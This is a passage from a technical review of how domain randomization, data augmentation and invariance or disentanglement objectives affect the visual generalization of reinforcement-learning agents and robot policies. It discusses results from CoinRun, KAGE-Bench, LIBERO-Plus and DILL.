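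Saliency maps can mislead, so two further tests matter more. In the first, an agent that saw only the scoreboard reached the target training reward of 5,000. In the second, the researchers covered the scoreboard during training, and the average reward on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the gains are probably real. But they are small compared with the remaining gap to 5,000, so the scoreboard was probably only part of the problem.

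Song and colleagues model an observation as two parts. Both depend on the state of the game, one in the same way in every level and the other in a way that changes between levels. In a minimal version, the right action is a number *s*, and the agent receives *s* together with a second number, which is *s* in some levels and −*s* in others. The agent outputs a weighted sum of the two. If it trains only on levels where both numbers are *s*, any two weights that add up to 1 give the right action. Gradient descent from zero gives each a weight of 0.5, because the two numbers are identical in training. In the other levels, the agent then always outputs 0.5*s* − 0.5*s* = 0. As with the moved coins in CoinRun, training on both kinds of level leaves only one perfect solution, which ignores the second number.

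Song and colleagues derive the same result for a standard linear control problem. With one level, many policies are equally good, but the best policy over all levels puts no weight on the part of the observation that varies. Like the earlier regression result, this concerns actions and doesn't settle what the intermediate layers encode.

The number of levels needed depends on the network. In one experiment, networks saw only the varying part, so they could succeed only by memorizing. One common design could memorize 30 levels but not 50, while a larger one couldn't memorize even two.

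### Random filters in front of the network

Ordinary domain randomization needs a simulator that can redraw its textures. *Network Randomization* instead puts one extra convolutional layer in front of the agent's network and gives that layer new random weights at every training iteration. During training, the agent sees the usual layout in strange colours and textures, except for 10% of the time, when it sees the unaltered frame. At test time, it averages its action probabilities over ten random versions of this layer.

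The agents trained on a single CoinRun level, and then only the background was changed. The table gives averages over three runs, and its last two columns use a measure called cycle-consistency.

| Training | Success, same background | Success, new backgrounds | Two-way consistency | Three-way consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 34.6% | 18.9% | 4.4% |
| Colours jittered | 100% | 43.1% | 32.2% | 15.6% |
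| Random filters | 95.0% | 76.7% | 64.7% | 39.3% |
| Random filters and matched features | 100% | 78.1% | 67.8% | 43.3% |

Random filters more than doubled success on backgrounds the agents had never seen. Adding an objective that rewards similar activations for filtered and unfiltered frames (last row) raised success on new backgrounds by only 1.4 points, less than the spread between runs. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the filters.

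To measure cycle-consistency, the researchers recorded people playing on the old and new backgrounds and fed the recordings to each agent. They took a frame from one recording, found the frame in a second recording with the most similar activations in the last hidden layer, and then searched the first recording for the best match to that second frame. The original frame counts as consistent if this round trip ends no more than one frame away from it. In the three-way version, the round trip goes through two other recordings, and the frame must meet the same standard in both orders.

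This is better evidence than the overlap scores for Dai and colleagues' robot-arm agents in two respects. Every agent processed the same recordings, so an agent's own failures couldn't change what it saw, and the measure uses the full activations instead of a two-dimensional plot. The researchers also made such plots, in which recordings from different backgrounds lined up for the agent trained with filters but were scattered for the ordinary agent.

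However, an agent's representations can be cycle-consistent without being invariant to the background. Suppose one unit holds the character's position, and another holds 0 on the old background and 10 on the new one. Each frame's best match is then the frame at the same position on the other background, and vice versa, so consistency is 100% even though the second unit identifies the background perfectly. High consistency shows that an agent arranges the situations in a level similarly on both backgrounds, but the agent could still encode the background separately.

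The benefit was smaller in a harder test, in which the researchers trained agents on 500 levels that used half of the game's visual themes and tested them on 1,000 levels that used the other half. Agents trained with filters completed 58.7% of the test levels, compared with 39.8% for agents whose training frames had random patches covered up.

The researchers also report that random filters beat ordinary domain randomization. In a 3D maze, agents scored 55 on new wall and floor styles after training with one set of styles, 218 after training with 16 sets, and 358 after training with one set and random filters. In a robot block-lifting task, the scores were 59 with one environment, 169 with 25, and 357 with filters. But 16 or 25 appearances is very few, given that Tobin and colleagues' detectors lost accuracy with fewer than 1,000. The filters worked better than a small amount of rendered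 variety, but they might not beat domain randomization at full scale.

### Changing one visual factor at a time

DMControl-GB is a common test for agents that control simulated bodies. Its settings include random colours for the body, ground and background, and natural videos playing behind the scene (*Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, 2026). *Dream to Generalize* (2025) reports that all the earlier methods in its comparison did poorly on the harder videos except SODA, which adds an objective that rewards invariance. *VIGOR* (2026) uses a broader test of this kind, with seven kinds of distraction at two levels of difficulty.

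In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) argue that most benchmarks change several things at once, so nobody can tell which one caused a failure. They built a simple platform game in which they could change each visual factor separately. They then trained a standard agent, which sees one frame at a time, on 34 pairs of training and test conditions. The table averages the results by factor.

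| Factor changed at test | Success before the change | Success after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Filters over the whole image, such as a shift in hue | 83% | 11% |
| Lighting effects | 82% | 16% |
| Colour of the level's layout | 86% | 32% |
| Background | 90% | 42% |
| Distracting objects | 81% | 56% |
| The character's own appearance | 76% | 60% |

These figures are optimistic, because each uses the best result a run reached at any point in training. A policy that ignores the screen and always runs right and jumps succeeds 59% of the time in this game, though with a much worse reward. Most of the changed images therefore led the agent to succeed less often than if it had ignored the screen, so they did more than deprive it of information.

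A little variety in training backgrounds made agents much less sensitive to new ones. On purple, lime and indigo backgrounds, which neither group had seen, agents trained on black lost 98.9% of their success rate, while agents trained on red, green and blue lost only 18.8%. Agents trained on a single photograph lost 9.6% when the photograph changed, perhaps because one photograph already contains many colours, and agents trained on three photographs lost nothing.

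The gain therefore extended to new backgrounds, but these experiments don't show whether it extended to other factors. The agents that failed on new filters and lights had trained without filters or lighting effects, and the comparison of background colours didn't include filters.

Cherepanov and colleagues also tried methods that alter the training images. Covering random patches with colour helped in seven of the eight hardest cases, but large gaps remained. Agents trained with random cropping and resizing failed to learn the game, probably because cropping moves objects on the screen and the agent needs their positions to time its jumps.

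### Camera viewpoints as shortcuts in robot data

Large robot policies learn mostly from recordings of many places and tasks, but *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that they can still learn shortcuts. It tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million recordings. When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, all three picked up a Coke can instead, a task from a different part of the collection.

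Their explanation is that such collections consist of many smaller datasets. Each dataset varies little, because a laboratory records a few tasks from a few camera positions, but the datasets differ greatly from one another because laboratories look different. A policy can therefore identify the dataset from the appearance of a scene and infer the task from the dataset.

They measure the strength of this shortcut with normalized mutual information. If *u* is a factor that matters to the task, such as the object's position, and *v* is one that doesn't, such as the viewpoint, it is

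2 × I(*u*;*v*) / (H(*u*) + H(*v*))

Here I is mutual information and H is entropy, both in bits. The measure is 0 when the factors are independent and 1 when each determines the other. For two equally large datasets that share no positions or viewpoints, it equals 4 / (*C* + 4), where *C* is the sum of the entropies of both factors within both datasets. With one viewpoint and one position in each dataset, *C* is 0 and the measure is 1. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common positions in each, *C* is 8 and the measure falls to 0.33.

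This fall overstates the benefit of diversity. I(*u*;*v*) itself stays at 1 bit because the viewpoint still reveals which dataset a scene comes from. The viewpoint now narrows the object's position to four possibilities instead of one, so the shortcut is less sufficient but just as available. Overlap would remove the shortcut completely, because if both datasets used the same viewpoints equally often, the viewpoint would reveal nothing about the position.

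Xing and colleagues tested their account in LIBERO, the set of simulated table-top tasks that Swann and colleagues also used. They trained each policy on two small datasets, each with its own range of viewpoints and its own object positions, and then swapped the pairings. They tested three policies:

- Diffusion Policy, which takes no instructions
- MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model trained from scratch
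- π0, a larger model that had already trained on a great deal of robot data

When viewpoints varied little within each dataset and differed greatly between the two, all three policies followed the shortcut and never succeeded on the swapped pairings. Success rose above zero as the researchers widened the range within each dataset or moved the two ranges closer together. The policies stopped doing the wrong task before they learned to do the right one. π0 followed the shortcut despite its pretraining, which matters because most current robot policies start from a pretrained model.

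In one exception, more varied object positions reduced the shortcut in the two models that take instructions but not in Diffusion Policy. Xing and colleagues suggest that without an instruction the policy can't tell which parts of the image matter. This is plausible, but the policies also differ in design, and the researchers deliberately used different settings for each.

They also raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving every task its own viewpoint, and MiniVLA's success on new combinations fell to zero. The viewpoints were more varied, but they were no longer independent of the task, and randomization depends on that independence.

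On a real robot arm, π0 was fine-tuned on one object seen from one camera and another object seen from a second camera. With the pairings swapped, it succeeded 20% of the time. Adding recordings of a third object from both cameras raised this to 75%. Generating artificial images of each scene from the other camera's position instead raised it to 55%. Generating images is closer to domain randomization, and the result shows that synthetic variety can reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut learned from real recordings. But all of these tests varied viewpoint, so they don't show the effect of random textures.

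### Randomized lights and cameras for a walking robot

For its humanoid walking test, *VLK* fine-tuned π0.5 on synthetic images of real environments, with and without visual randomization. The success rate was 41% without randomization, 87% with randomized lighting alone, and 90% when both lighting and cameras were randomized.

Varying the lighting accounts for nearly all of the gain. Since every policy faced both kinds of change, the policy trained only on varied lighting must have handled most of the altered cameras too. Perhaps walking towards an object doesn't require a very precise view, or the camera changes were mild. Pretraining on a wide range of real scenes also wasn't enough to make π0.5 robust to new lighting, given the low figure of 41%.

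The researchers take the drop from 90% to 41% as a sign that visual variation matters for transfer to the real robot. The fully randomized system did transfer well, reaching its target in 39 of 40 real walking trials. But they compared the versions only in simulation, and the tests varied the same two factors as the training. The comparison is therefore good evidence of robustness only to the kinds of change used in training.

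### Which changes still defeat large policies

Large policies trained on randomized scenes can succeed about as often in those scenes as in ordinary ones. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSeed*, trained six versions of the robot policy ABot-M0 on ordinary and randomized demonstrations of 50 two-armed tasks. Every version's success rate in randomized scenes was within 0.8 percentage points of its rate in ordinary ones. The version that did best in ordinary scenes succeeded 85.9% of the time there and 85.1% of the time in randomized ones.

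*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests models outside their training conditions on 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks, made by changing seven kinds of condition. The table gives its success rates for π0, for OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four groups of LIBERO tasks together, and for OpenVLA-OFT after further training on varied scenes. The last two columns give newer results for MCF-Proto, from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), and for ABot-M0, from Ma and colleagues.

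| Change at test | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT, all task groups | OpenVLA-OFT, further trained | MCF-Proto | ABot-M0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 85.0% | 92.7% | 94.9% | 98.3% | 94.9% |
| Background textures | 81.4% | 91.0% | 93.9% | 93.3% | 94.1% |
| Image noise | 79.0% | 78.6% | 89.3% | 84.0% | 90.2% |
| Wording of the instruction | 58.8% | 81.0% | 85.8% | 80.1% | 83.9% |
| Arrangement of objects | 68.9% | 68.7% | 77.6% | 82.1% | 79.1% |
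| Camera viewpoint | 13.8% | 55.6% | 92.8% | 69.7% | 65.7% |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.0% | 21.7% | 30.3% | 66.0% | 60.8% |

New lights and textures are now minor problems for the best of these policies, but a moved camera or an unusual starting pose still causes about a third of attempts to fail, even with the 2026 models. ABot-M0 succeeded 96.8% of the time on the original tasks, so testing it only on those would not reveal its weaknesses.

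Further training on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations raised OpenVLA-OFT's success with new viewpoints by 37 points but its success with new starting poses by only 9. A new pose requires the arm to take a different path, so the policy must learn new movements as well as a new way of reading images, and changing the textures can't teach it the movements. Fei and colleagues built the training set with their own automated system for producing variations, so the improvement with viewpoints probably shows what a policy can learn within a range of variations, not how far it generalizes beyond that range.

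Some of the robustness comes from the robot's hardware. OpenVLA-OFT uses a second camera on the robot's wrist, which views the object from close up. Fei and colleagues also tested the standard version of this policy, which isn't in the table, with and without the wrist camera. It did equally well either way with new backgrounds, but removing the wrist camera lowered success from 88.7% to 76.8% with new lighting and from 56.4% to 10.4% with new viewpoints. When the researchers blacked out the main camera, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded between 43% and 67% of the time. A policy may therefore tolerate a change without having learned an invariant representation of the scene, because the change barely affects the view from one of its cameras.

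A policy that ignores scenery may still have learned the wrong task. Several of the policies coped well with added objects but failed when the target object was in a new position, which suggests they had memorized positions. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks with a blank instruction as with the usual one, and it almost never succeeded when the instruction named a different object in the same scene. Similarly, the CoinRun agents ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin. Newer policies can do better if the training scenes make the instruction necessary. In *InstructMove*, where several objects are always plausible targets, π0.5 did nearly as well with unfamiliar object categories as with familiar ones, though instructions about spatial relations remained difficult.

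### What success rates can't distinguish

Two changes can do more damage together than they would if their effects were independent, even when a policy's representations are not entangled. Researchers often draw conclusions about representations from such results, as Fei and colleagues did when they concluded that the policy's representations were entangled. To see how separate representations can produce the same result, suppose new lighting makes the gripper miss by 1 cm to the right, a new viewpoint adds another 1 cm in the same direction, and a grasp tolerates an error of 1.5 cm. The policy always succeeds with either change alone and always fails with both, even if it processes lighting and viewpoint in separate units. On Fei and colleagues' measure, where a negative score means that the changes interact badly, this policy scores −0.11.

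A theorem from Cherepanov and colleagues makes the general limitation precise. For a policy without memory, they combine the simulator's rendering and the policy's choice into one formula:

P(action | state, look) = sum over all images of P(action | image) × P(image | state, look)

The state is the true situation, such as where the ball is, and the look is everything that affects only the image. They prove that the rendering and the network affect a policy's success under any look only through its action probabilities in each state under that look. So two policies with the same action probabilities for every state and look get the same score on every visual test, regardless of what their layers contain.

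Robustness is therefore consistent with all three views of randomization. In the red-ball example, a network could output the right position on every table whether its units each encoded a nameable property, ignored texture but mixed other properties together, or still encoded texture that the last step cancels, so testing on more tables would not distinguish these cases.

Behavioural tests can rule out full invariance to texture but can't confirm it. If a policy without memory acts differently when only the texture changes, at least one of its layers varies with texture.

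## Whether invariance or disentanglement has to be trained for directly

If varied scenes alone gave a network a cleaner representation, an extra training objective that rewards one would be redundant. Researchers have tried such objectives for both invariance and disentanglement. In the most informative experiments, the networks being compared train on the same varied images and only the objective differs. Two earlier results disagree about how much the objective adds. In CoinRun, random filters produced nearly all of the gain on new backgrounds, and matching the activations added little. But Slaoui and colleagues' pole-balancing agent varied much less across backgrounds once they trained it to give the same activations for all of them.

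### Invariance defined by future reward

Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, added an invariance objective to the randomized training of robot arms and called the method IBIT. Their simulator randomized the colours and textures of the background and table, while the arm and its target always looked the same. The objective sets a target for the distance between the representations of any two images:

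target distance = difference in predicted reward + γ × difference between predicted next states

Here γ is 0.99, and training minimizes the squared difference between the actual distance and the target. Two images of the red ball in the same place, one on a plain table and one on a checked table, lead to the same future rewards, so their target distance is zero. If the ball is in a different place in each image, future rewards differ and the representations should differ too. The software can compare any two images, so nobody has to label which ones show the same situation. A variant called IBIT-REx also penalizes the network for predicting rewards and next states better in some randomized scenes than in others.

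The comparison agent used DrQ, a standard algorithm that randomly shifts and crops its training images. It trained on the same randomized scenes as IBIT, so the main difference was the objective. In a t-SNE plot for a reaching task, IBIT's activations for equivalent situations lay close together even when the scenes looked very different. DrQ's activations reflected expected future reward, but those for equivalent situations in different-looking scenes did not lie close together. The finding that randomized scenes and augmentation had not made DrQ's representation invariant is firmer than the finding about IBIT, because separation on a t-SNE plot is better evidence than overlap.

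The evidence on behaviour is less certain. In simulation, agents without the objective overfitted to their training scenes, while both versions of IBIT coped with unseen scenes in most tasks. On a real Jaco arm, the best IBIT policy touched its target in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 7 for IBIT-REx and 5 for DrQ. With so few attempts, IBIT would get at least 8 of the 13 combined IBIT and DrQ successes about 17% of the time even if its policy and DrQ's were equally good. The agents also trained on only five randomized scenes at a time, so DrQ may have overfitted for lack of variety. More scenes might have helped it as much as the new objective did.

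### Why randomization slows reinforcement learning

A network that learns from rewards must work out both what is in the image and what to do about it, and the reward is a weak and noisy training signal for both. Random textures make the same situation look different each time, which adds noise to every update. On difficult tasks, the agent may learn nothing. Amiranashvili, Argus and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-training of Deep RL Agents for Improved Learning under Domain Randomization*, argue that ignoring textures is a perception problem, which a network can learn to solve more efficiently from images than from rewards.

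Their simulator renders each moment twice, once with random textures and a slightly moved camera, and once with a fixed plain look. An encoder compresses three consecutive randomized frames into 50 numbers, and a decoder network learns to redraw the plain version from them. The decoder also learns to draw the next plain frame when given the agent's action, so the 50 numbers must include information about motion. The researchers then discard the decoder and start reinforcement learning from the trained encoder.

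They tested this on six simulated control tasks, where a perfect score is close to 1,000. Every agent had 500,000 interactions with the simulator, and the pre-trained ones used 100,000 of these to collect images. The test scenes had textures that the agents had not seen.

| Training | Average score over the six tasks |
|---|---|
| DrQ from scratch | 428 |
| RAD, a similar algorithm, from scratch | 466 |
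| DrQ after contrastive pre-training | 578 |
| DrQ after learning to redraw plain scenes | 702 |

The contrastive version pulled together the representations of two randomized renderings of the same situation, much like the training in von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem. It beat the redrawing method on two of the six tasks but did worse on average.

These gains may partly reflect faster learning, since DrQ might catch up with longer training. Results were worse when the researchers froze the encoder or kept the redrawing objective during reinforcement learning. The invariance objective therefore didn't have to stay in place, and it worked best as pretraining that reinforcement learning could later modify.

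The method also helped a robot stack cubes. An existing system succeeded 90% of the time in simulation, but only 48% with randomly coloured backgrounds, even though it increased the randomization gradually. Pre-training raised the 48% by 29 points. On six real-world backgrounds, the pre-trained policy succeeded 60% of the time and the existing system 15%. The pre-trained policy still failed on red, blue and black backgrounds, which resembled the cubes or the gripper.

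### How much the images contribute

An added objective depends on the variety of the images it works with. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* presents a method that splits each representation into a content half and a style half, and gives the policy only the content. Three objectives shape the split:

- The content must stay the same when the software alters the image.
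- The content of the altered image and the style of the original must together be enough to rebuild the original's representation.
- The content and the agent's action must predict the next content.

The training images came from one fixed environment, altered either by blending in another photograph or by applying a random filter. On a task of swinging up a pole in front of unfamiliar videos, the method scored 725. SVEA, an earlier algorithm that uses augmented images without such a split, scored 393 with one kind of alteration and 592 with both. So about 60% of the difference between 393 and 725 came from the images and the rest from the new method. With only one kind of alteration, the new method scored 519 for blended photographs and 213 for random filters. Its objectives therefore improved the score when both algorithms used the same two kinds of alteration, but did not make up for the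 loss of either kind.

Real robots have a further difficulty, because recording demonstrations is expensive. Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2025), in *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, therefore add images of motionless scenes, which need no recorded actions. Their objective minimizes the squared distance between the features of images that show the same situation from different cameras, in different light or with different clutter. For images of different situations, the penalty is

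max(0, 0.5 − squared distance)

so training pushes them apart until the squared distance reaches 0.5. On real robots, the full method achieved success rates about 40% higher than ordinary imitation of demonstrations, and over 18% higher than training on demonstrations that generative models had altered.

Those comparisons mix the effect of the objective with that of the extra images. A better test used the same DROID recordings for training with and without the added objectives. From unfamiliar viewpoints, success rose with the added objectives from 20% to 60% at putting a pen in a cup and from 30% to 70% at putting a book in a container. Success with distracting objects rose by 20 percentage points on each task.

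However, besides rewarding invariance, the method trains the encoder to predict how the camera moved between two views and where the important objects are in the image. Adding these tasks raised success from new viewpoints by 25 points and success with distractors by 32.5. To predict the camera's movement, the encoder has to keep information about the camera. The invariance objective applies to the output of a small network on top of the encoder. This resembles von Kügelgen and colleagues' encoders, which seemed to become invariant mainly in their final stage. The method's success is therefore not evidence that the encoder itself should be invariant.

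A greater variety of environments also still helped. With 10 altered versions of each situation, success from new viewpoints rose from 27% with 100 environments to 43% with 10,000.

### Separate spaces for the task and the scene

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful comparison at equal data. Its method, DILL, trains two encoders on short video clips of robots. The task encoder learns to give similar outputs for the same clip under different visual conditions, including new viewpoints, backgrounds, lighting, noise and blur. The domain encoder learns to give similar outputs for different clips under the same conditions.

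Another objective pushes the combined outputs of the two encoders towards a Gaussian distribution in which every number is independent of the others. If this worked exactly, the task outputs would contain no information about the domain outputs. The researchers then train the robot policy to predict the task encoder's output for the next few frames, and to keep the policy's representation of the present separate from the domain encoder's output.

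They tested the policies on the LIBERO tasks that Xing and colleagues used to study camera shortcuts. In training, the camera always showed five tasks from the left and five from the right, and the test swapped these views. The last column gives the share of swapped trials in which the policy did a task trained from that view instead of the instructed one.

| Training | Success, usual views | Success, views in between | Success, swapped views | Followed the view |
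|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68% | 22% | 0% | 73% |
| Ordinary, with augmented data | 82% | 10% | 2% | 69% |
| Predicting the future in a mixed representation | 76% | 24% | 0% | 65% |
| Separate spaces without predicting the future | 50% | 62% | 62% | 3% |
| Full method | 66% | 62% | 58% | 5% |

All the rows except the first used the same augmented data. Ordinary training on these data had almost no effect on the shortcut, and learning to predict the future in a representation that mixed task and scene had almost none either. Separating task from scene in the representation nearly removed the shortcut.

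On the visual changes in LIBERO-Plus, the full method succeeded 69.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for ordinary training with the same augmented data. Both succeeded about 82% of the time on the original tasks. The largest gap was for image noise, where the rates were 68.7% and 6.3%.

This is good evidence for the objective, but it doesn't show that ordinary domain randomization would fail. The augmented images were used in an earlier stage of training, on other robot data. The final stage used unaltered LIBERO recordings, in which the shortcut worked perfectly. Park and colleagues' classifiers also lost the benefit of randomized textures when further training made texture predictive again. DILL may have done better because its objectives remained active in the final stage. Randomizing the final recordings might have achieved much of the same gain. Fei and colleagues' policy, for example,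 got much better at handling new viewpoints through ordinary training on varied scenes.

The representations changed as intended. Kim and colleagues measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In the part of the policy that determines the action, it averaged 0.94 for the same clip under different conditions and 0.55 for different clips under the same conditions.

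Even so, DILL separates the task from the scene as two blocks but doesn't disentangle the factors within the task space. Its objectives there depend only on the angles between task vectors and on how closely the combined outputs match a round Gaussian cloud. Neither changes if all the task vectors rotate together. Units that hold position *p* and size *s* could therefore hold (*p* + *s*)/√2 and (*p* − *s*)/√2 instead, without changing the objectives' values.

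### Training against a visual cue

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, try to remove a cue's influence without adding any varied images. During training, a small classifier tries to name the task from the visual features, and the visual layers learn to make it fail. These layers therefore minimize

error in the robot's actions − *w* × error of the classifier

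where *w* sets the strength of the second term. The name of the task should come from the instruction, so a policy that can't easily get it from the image has to pay attention to the words.

In a two-task version of the camera test, π0's success with swapped views rose from 0% to 48%, and its rate of doing the wrong task fell from 99% to 0%. The success rate of SmolVLA, a smaller model, rose from 10% to 73%. The method was less reliable for π0.5. One of three training runs still followed the view about 90% of the time, and success with the usual views fell from 66% to 45%. The researchers chose *w* for each model partly by its success on mismatched cues, so the gains are probably overstated.

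By the end of training, the classifier did no better than chance, but linear probes that the researchers trained afterwards could still identify the task from the visual features. They attribute this to the features changing throughout training, which made the task cue hard to rely on but did not erase it. This fits the view that a network can keep information without relying on it, even when it is explicitly trained to remove that information.

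The scrubbed and ordinary policies trained on the same recordings, but no policy in the comparison trained on randomized scenes. The experiment therefore shows that an objective can reduce reliance on a cue without more varied data, but not whether it works better than varying the cue. IBIT, DILL and Amiranashvili and colleagues' pre-training were each compared with ordinary training on the same or similarly varied images, and Yang and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in their tests with DROID. The added objective helped in each case, though it also used extra computation or information, such as which images show the same situation.

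### Why disentanglement needs an extra signal

None of these methods has to separate the remaining factors from one another, and unlabelled images alone can't determine how to separate them. Suppose the ball's position *p* and size *s* are independent standard Gaussians. Then (*p* + *s*)/√2 and (*p* − *s*)/√2 are also independent standard Gaussians. A program could sample these two mixtures instead, convert them back to *p* and *s*, and draw images with exactly the same distribution, so no one could tell from the images alone which pair it had sampled.

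Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that this problem is general unless one makes further assumptions about the model and the data. Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues tested one way around it in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (2020). They rendered a million images of a three-jointed robot finger that moves a cube in a bowl, and took 1,809 photographs of the real version. Seven factors determined each scene: the three joint angles, the cube's two position coordinates, its rotation and its colour. The finger can't pass through the cube, so some combinations were impossible and the factors were not fully independent.

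Researchers trained 1,080 variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct it. Half learned from single images, and half from pairs of images that differed in exactly one factor. Only networks trained on pairs became fully disentangled, and 29% of them scored above 0.99 on D. A simulator can easily produce such pairs, but ordinary randomization doesn't, because it changes many factors at once. Its training objective also doesn't use information about which factors stayed fixed.

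### Whether disentanglement helps with unfamiliar images

Dittadi and colleagues then froze the networks and trained small models to predict the scene's factors from the compressed representations. They trained these models on only some of the cube's colours and tested them on others.

When the encoder had already seen the new colours, higher disentanglement scores correlated with lower prediction error. The correlation was strong for boosted decision trees and mild for small neural networks. This makes sense because a decision tree splits on one unit at a time, while a neural network can combine several units to separate factors that are mixed across them.

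The relationship weakened when the colours were also new to the encoder, and it was minor at best for photographs of the real robot. Disentanglement can help a later model use a good representation of a familiar scene, but an unfamiliar image may disrupt the encoder's outputs before they reach that model. Adding random noise to the encoder's training images, a simple form of data augmentation, made no difference when the encoder had been trained on the colours but significantly improved predictions on images unfamiliar to it. With noise, the average error in each of the cube's position coordinates was below 5% of its range, even on real photographs. In this experiment, noise did more than disentanglement to reduce the gap between simulated and real images.

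In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) extended the work from predicting factors to controlling the finger. They trained 240 encoders, half of them on pairs, then used the frozen encoders to train 11,520 policies to reach for the cube or push it to a goal. The policies also received the joint angles and speeds. Each policy saw four cube colours in training. The tests used colours that only the encoder had seen, colours new to both encoder and policy, a sphere instead of the cube, and the real robot.

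A simple test of an encoder reliably predicted how well policies using it would generalize. The researchers trained small neural networks to predict the scene's factors from the encoder's output, then measured their error on unfamiliar images. Encoders with lower error tended to support policies that generalized better. Training a policy to reach for the cube takes about 1,000 times as much computation as the test, and pushing takes ten times as much as reaching. The test is also useful for choosing an encoder because it measures generalization directly, whereas a disentanglement score measures how the factors are arranged.

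Many policies were surprisingly robust, and some worked on the real robot without fine-tuning or domain randomization. The encoders' training images still varied widely, with different finger and cube positions and eight cube colours, and half of the encoders were trained with noise. The simulated images were also rendered realistically from the same viewpoint as the real camera. Random textures therefore aren't always necessary for transfer when the simulator looks much like the real scene.

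### When invariance is enough

A robot with one fixed task probably needs only invariance to known nuisance factors, because its policy can learn to combine units that mix the remaining factors. Pre-training on randomized scenes is then a reasonable way to get that invariance sooner.

Separate factors become more useful when someone reuses the representation with little data. Suppose the new task is to report the ball's size, and the ball is at *p* = 0 in every training image. The two mixed units then hold *s* and −*s*. A decision tree might use only the first unit, which works in training. But when the ball appears at *p* = 0.5, that unit holds *s* + 0.5, so the answer is wrong by 0.5. If one unit had held *s* and another *p*, only the size unit would have varied in training, so the tree would have had to use it. A linear model trained by gradient descent from zero would avoid the error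 even with the mixed units, because it would give them weights of ½ and −½, which cancel *p*. The value of disentanglement therefore depends on both the task and the model that uses the representation.

Correlated factors are a harder case. If large balls usually lie to the right in the new training data, a model may use position as a clue to size even when position and size have separate units. Disentanglement doesn't remove the correlation, but it lets a person who knows about the problem delete the position unit and keep the size information. If each unit mixed the two factors, deleting either unit would damage the information about both.

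Strong invariance can discard information that a later task may need. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it can also lower performance on the original task under familiar conditions. In their camera test, ordinary training with augmented data succeeded 82% of the time from the usual views, compared with 66% for DILL, so DILL would be the worse choice for a robot whose camera never moves.
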